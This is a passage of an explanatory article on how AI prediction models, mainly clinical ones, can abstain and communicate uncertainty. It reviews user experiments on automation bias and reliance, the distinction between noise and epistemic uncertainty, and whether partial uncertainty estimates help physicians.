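Some models can abstain, giving no prediction for a difficult case and passing it to a person. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends abstention when epistemic uncertainty is high, and further evaluation of the patient when noise is high. The simplest rule uses the stated confidence. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a human review, counting the reviewer's own mistakes, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%.

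LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines, and 67% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without calibrated abstention.

An abstention rule fails when the model is confidently wrong. For example, predictions from networks trained on the same wrong labels will agree, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty of a badly biased model may be low. The model would then answer the cases that most need a person.

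Conformal sets don't solve this. Some developers let a model answer only when its set contains a single diagnosis, but *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) explains that the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these sets separately. For a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers is always right. If half of the sets contain both, an overall coverage of 90% means that the single answers are right only 80% of the time. In practice, models are often more accurate on the cases where they give a single answer than on the rest, but that depends on the model's confidence scores, not on the conformal method.

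Abstention can also change what the person does. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The first three patients came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the model's predictions or only some, with the message that the model "defers to you" in place of the rest. These are the results for the conditions that the model got wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers also withheld:

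| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed the unnecessary treatments they had caused, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the no-AI cases always came first. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable, and in that comparison withholding left missed treatments almost unchanged.

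The experiment probably overstates the benefit of abstention. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system caught every wrong one. A hospital's software would have to rely on the model's confidence and would miss wrong predictions made with high confidence.

### What people do when they see uncertainty

Many organisations fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Stating the uncertainty about facts such as migration figures lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

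The aim is for people to rely on a model's predictions when they are right and overrule them when they are wrong. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess, from eight facts about a person, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, participants could switch to the model's answer. Some also saw a statement that the model was right "N times out of 10" for similar people.

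Participants who saw the confidence score switched to the model's prediction more often when the score was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. But seeing the score didn't significantly improve participants' final accuracy. On their own, they were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Because the model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level, they would have done best to follow it every time. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

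Other experiments found gains in accuracy. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) compared no AI, a prediction, and a prediction with its uncertainty, starting with 445 participants. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) reported in *Balancing the Unknown* that adding the uncertainty improved performance across three experiments. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. The advantage must come from the varying size, since people can see from a longer list that a case is hard.

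The way uncertainty is stated also affects how people respond to it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening task in which stating uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust their reliance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes hedged wording that made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy.

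More detail about uncertainty can even be counterproductive. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with answers from a language model. Marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments made people agree with the model more often, but they were no better at finding its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

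### Showing noise and ignorance separately

Two research groups have tested whether people respond differently to noise and epistemic uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues had participants estimate a house price, see an AI estimate with a range, and revise their answer. They measured reliance as how far a participant moved toward the AI's estimate, divided by the gap between that estimate and the participant's first answer. Someone who starts at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a reliance of 0.5.

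In the first experiment, 80 people saw ranges whose width the researchers attributed either to noise or to lack of knowledge. People relied less on the advice as the ranges widened, but the stated cause made no significant difference. In the second, another 80 people saw the range either alone or with separate ratings for noise and epistemic uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them, also not a significant difference. Average reliance was 0.88 when both ratings were "very low" and 0.18 when both were "very high". In at least half of the answers given when both were "very high", people ignored the advice entirely.

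In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 participants predicted health insurance costs. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance, but noise reduced it more. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier abstract apparently about the same experiment, reports that participants trusted a prediction more when it came with a low stated uncertainty than when it came alone.

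People should do nearly the opposite. Suppose a person's estimate of the average cost has error variance a, and the AI's has error variance b. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the best weight for the AI's estimate is a/(a + b). Noise doesn't appear in this formula because it makes the outcome equally unpredictable for both. So people should rely less on advice when the adviser lacks knowledge, but not merely because the outcome is noisy.

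However, treating the two labels alike was reasonable in the first house price experiment. The researchers made the AI's estimate miss the true price by three-quarters of the stated percentage under either label, so the label gave no information about the quality of the advice. They also called noise "data uncertainty", which participants could easily take to mean faulty data, even after a tutorial.

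Clinicians say they want different displays for the two kinds of uncertainty. LaRocco and colleagues described to clinicians an AI system that passes a prescription to a clinician for review. When several treatments were equally well supported, 71% wanted a summary of the options and 15% wanted no recommendation. When the system had seen too few similar patients, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted no recommendation. These are stated preferences, mostly from one university hospital system, and the scenarios assume that the software can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

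### Useful for a population, uncertain for one patient

Barreñada and colleagues don't think the disagreement between their ovarian tumour models should stop a hospital from using one. They argue that using a model is justified if it leads to better decisions across the population, which doesn't require a trustworthy estimate for each person.

In the earlier example of findings A and B, each model assigns a 24% risk of cancer to the half of patients with its finding and 6% to the rest. Suppose doctors refer patients whose risk is above 10%, which implies that they consider missing a cancer as bad as making nine unnecessary referrals. Per 1,000 patients, using either model leads to 380 unnecessary referrals and 30 missed cancers, for a total harm of 380 + 9 × 30 = 650. The harm would be 850 if doctors referred everyone and 1,350 if they referred no one. Both models are therefore worth using,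 even though they disagree about half of the patients.

A model with both findings would lower the total only to 625. Resolving much of the individual disagreement may therefore bring the population little benefit, although it matters to the patient deciding about surgery. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that doctors should discuss the uncertainty with patients, and that AI should inform care rather than dictate it.

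### Is a partial statement better than none?

Developers can use their own data to calculate the effect of sampling, but not the effect of unrecorded diagnoses. Should they state the part of the uncertainty they can calculate?

Jiménez and colleagues argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are suitable for high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand the estimates' limits and developers acknowledge them. Barreñada and colleagues are more lenient, writing that abstaining on the basis of estimation uncertainty alone may be "a good start", although estimation uncertainty was only a small part of the total in their own study when the training samples were large.

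The experiments give some support to the worry about false assurance. People relied more on the AI when the stated uncertainty was low, so an interval that is narrow only because it omits most of the uncertainty will probably make them overconfident. But leaving the interval out doesn't make people cautious where they need to be. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who saw no confidence scores followed weak predictions about as readily as strong ones. The evidence on this point is mixed, however. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) found that people stayed furthest from a model's estimate when they were shown no information about its uncertainty.

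An uncertainty estimate that covers only some sources of error is most useful as a warning. If sampling alone could move a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 50%, the physician has reason to distrust the prediction, and the omitted sources are unlikely to change that. A narrow range does not give the physician as much reason to trust the prediction, because the omitted sources could still be large.

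Developers can also state the assumption behind the range. Suppose the model's estimate is 30%, with a range of 25% to 35% from sampling. The hospital could report that range "if our records are complete", and add that it becomes 31% to 44% if staff miss one sepsis case in five. This requires only a plausible rate of missed diagnoses, not the true one. It is unclear whether physicians would use such a statement well. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues and the first one by Holstein and colleagues, the stated uncertainty matched the AI's actual errors, so neither shows how people respond to a range that depends on doubtful records.
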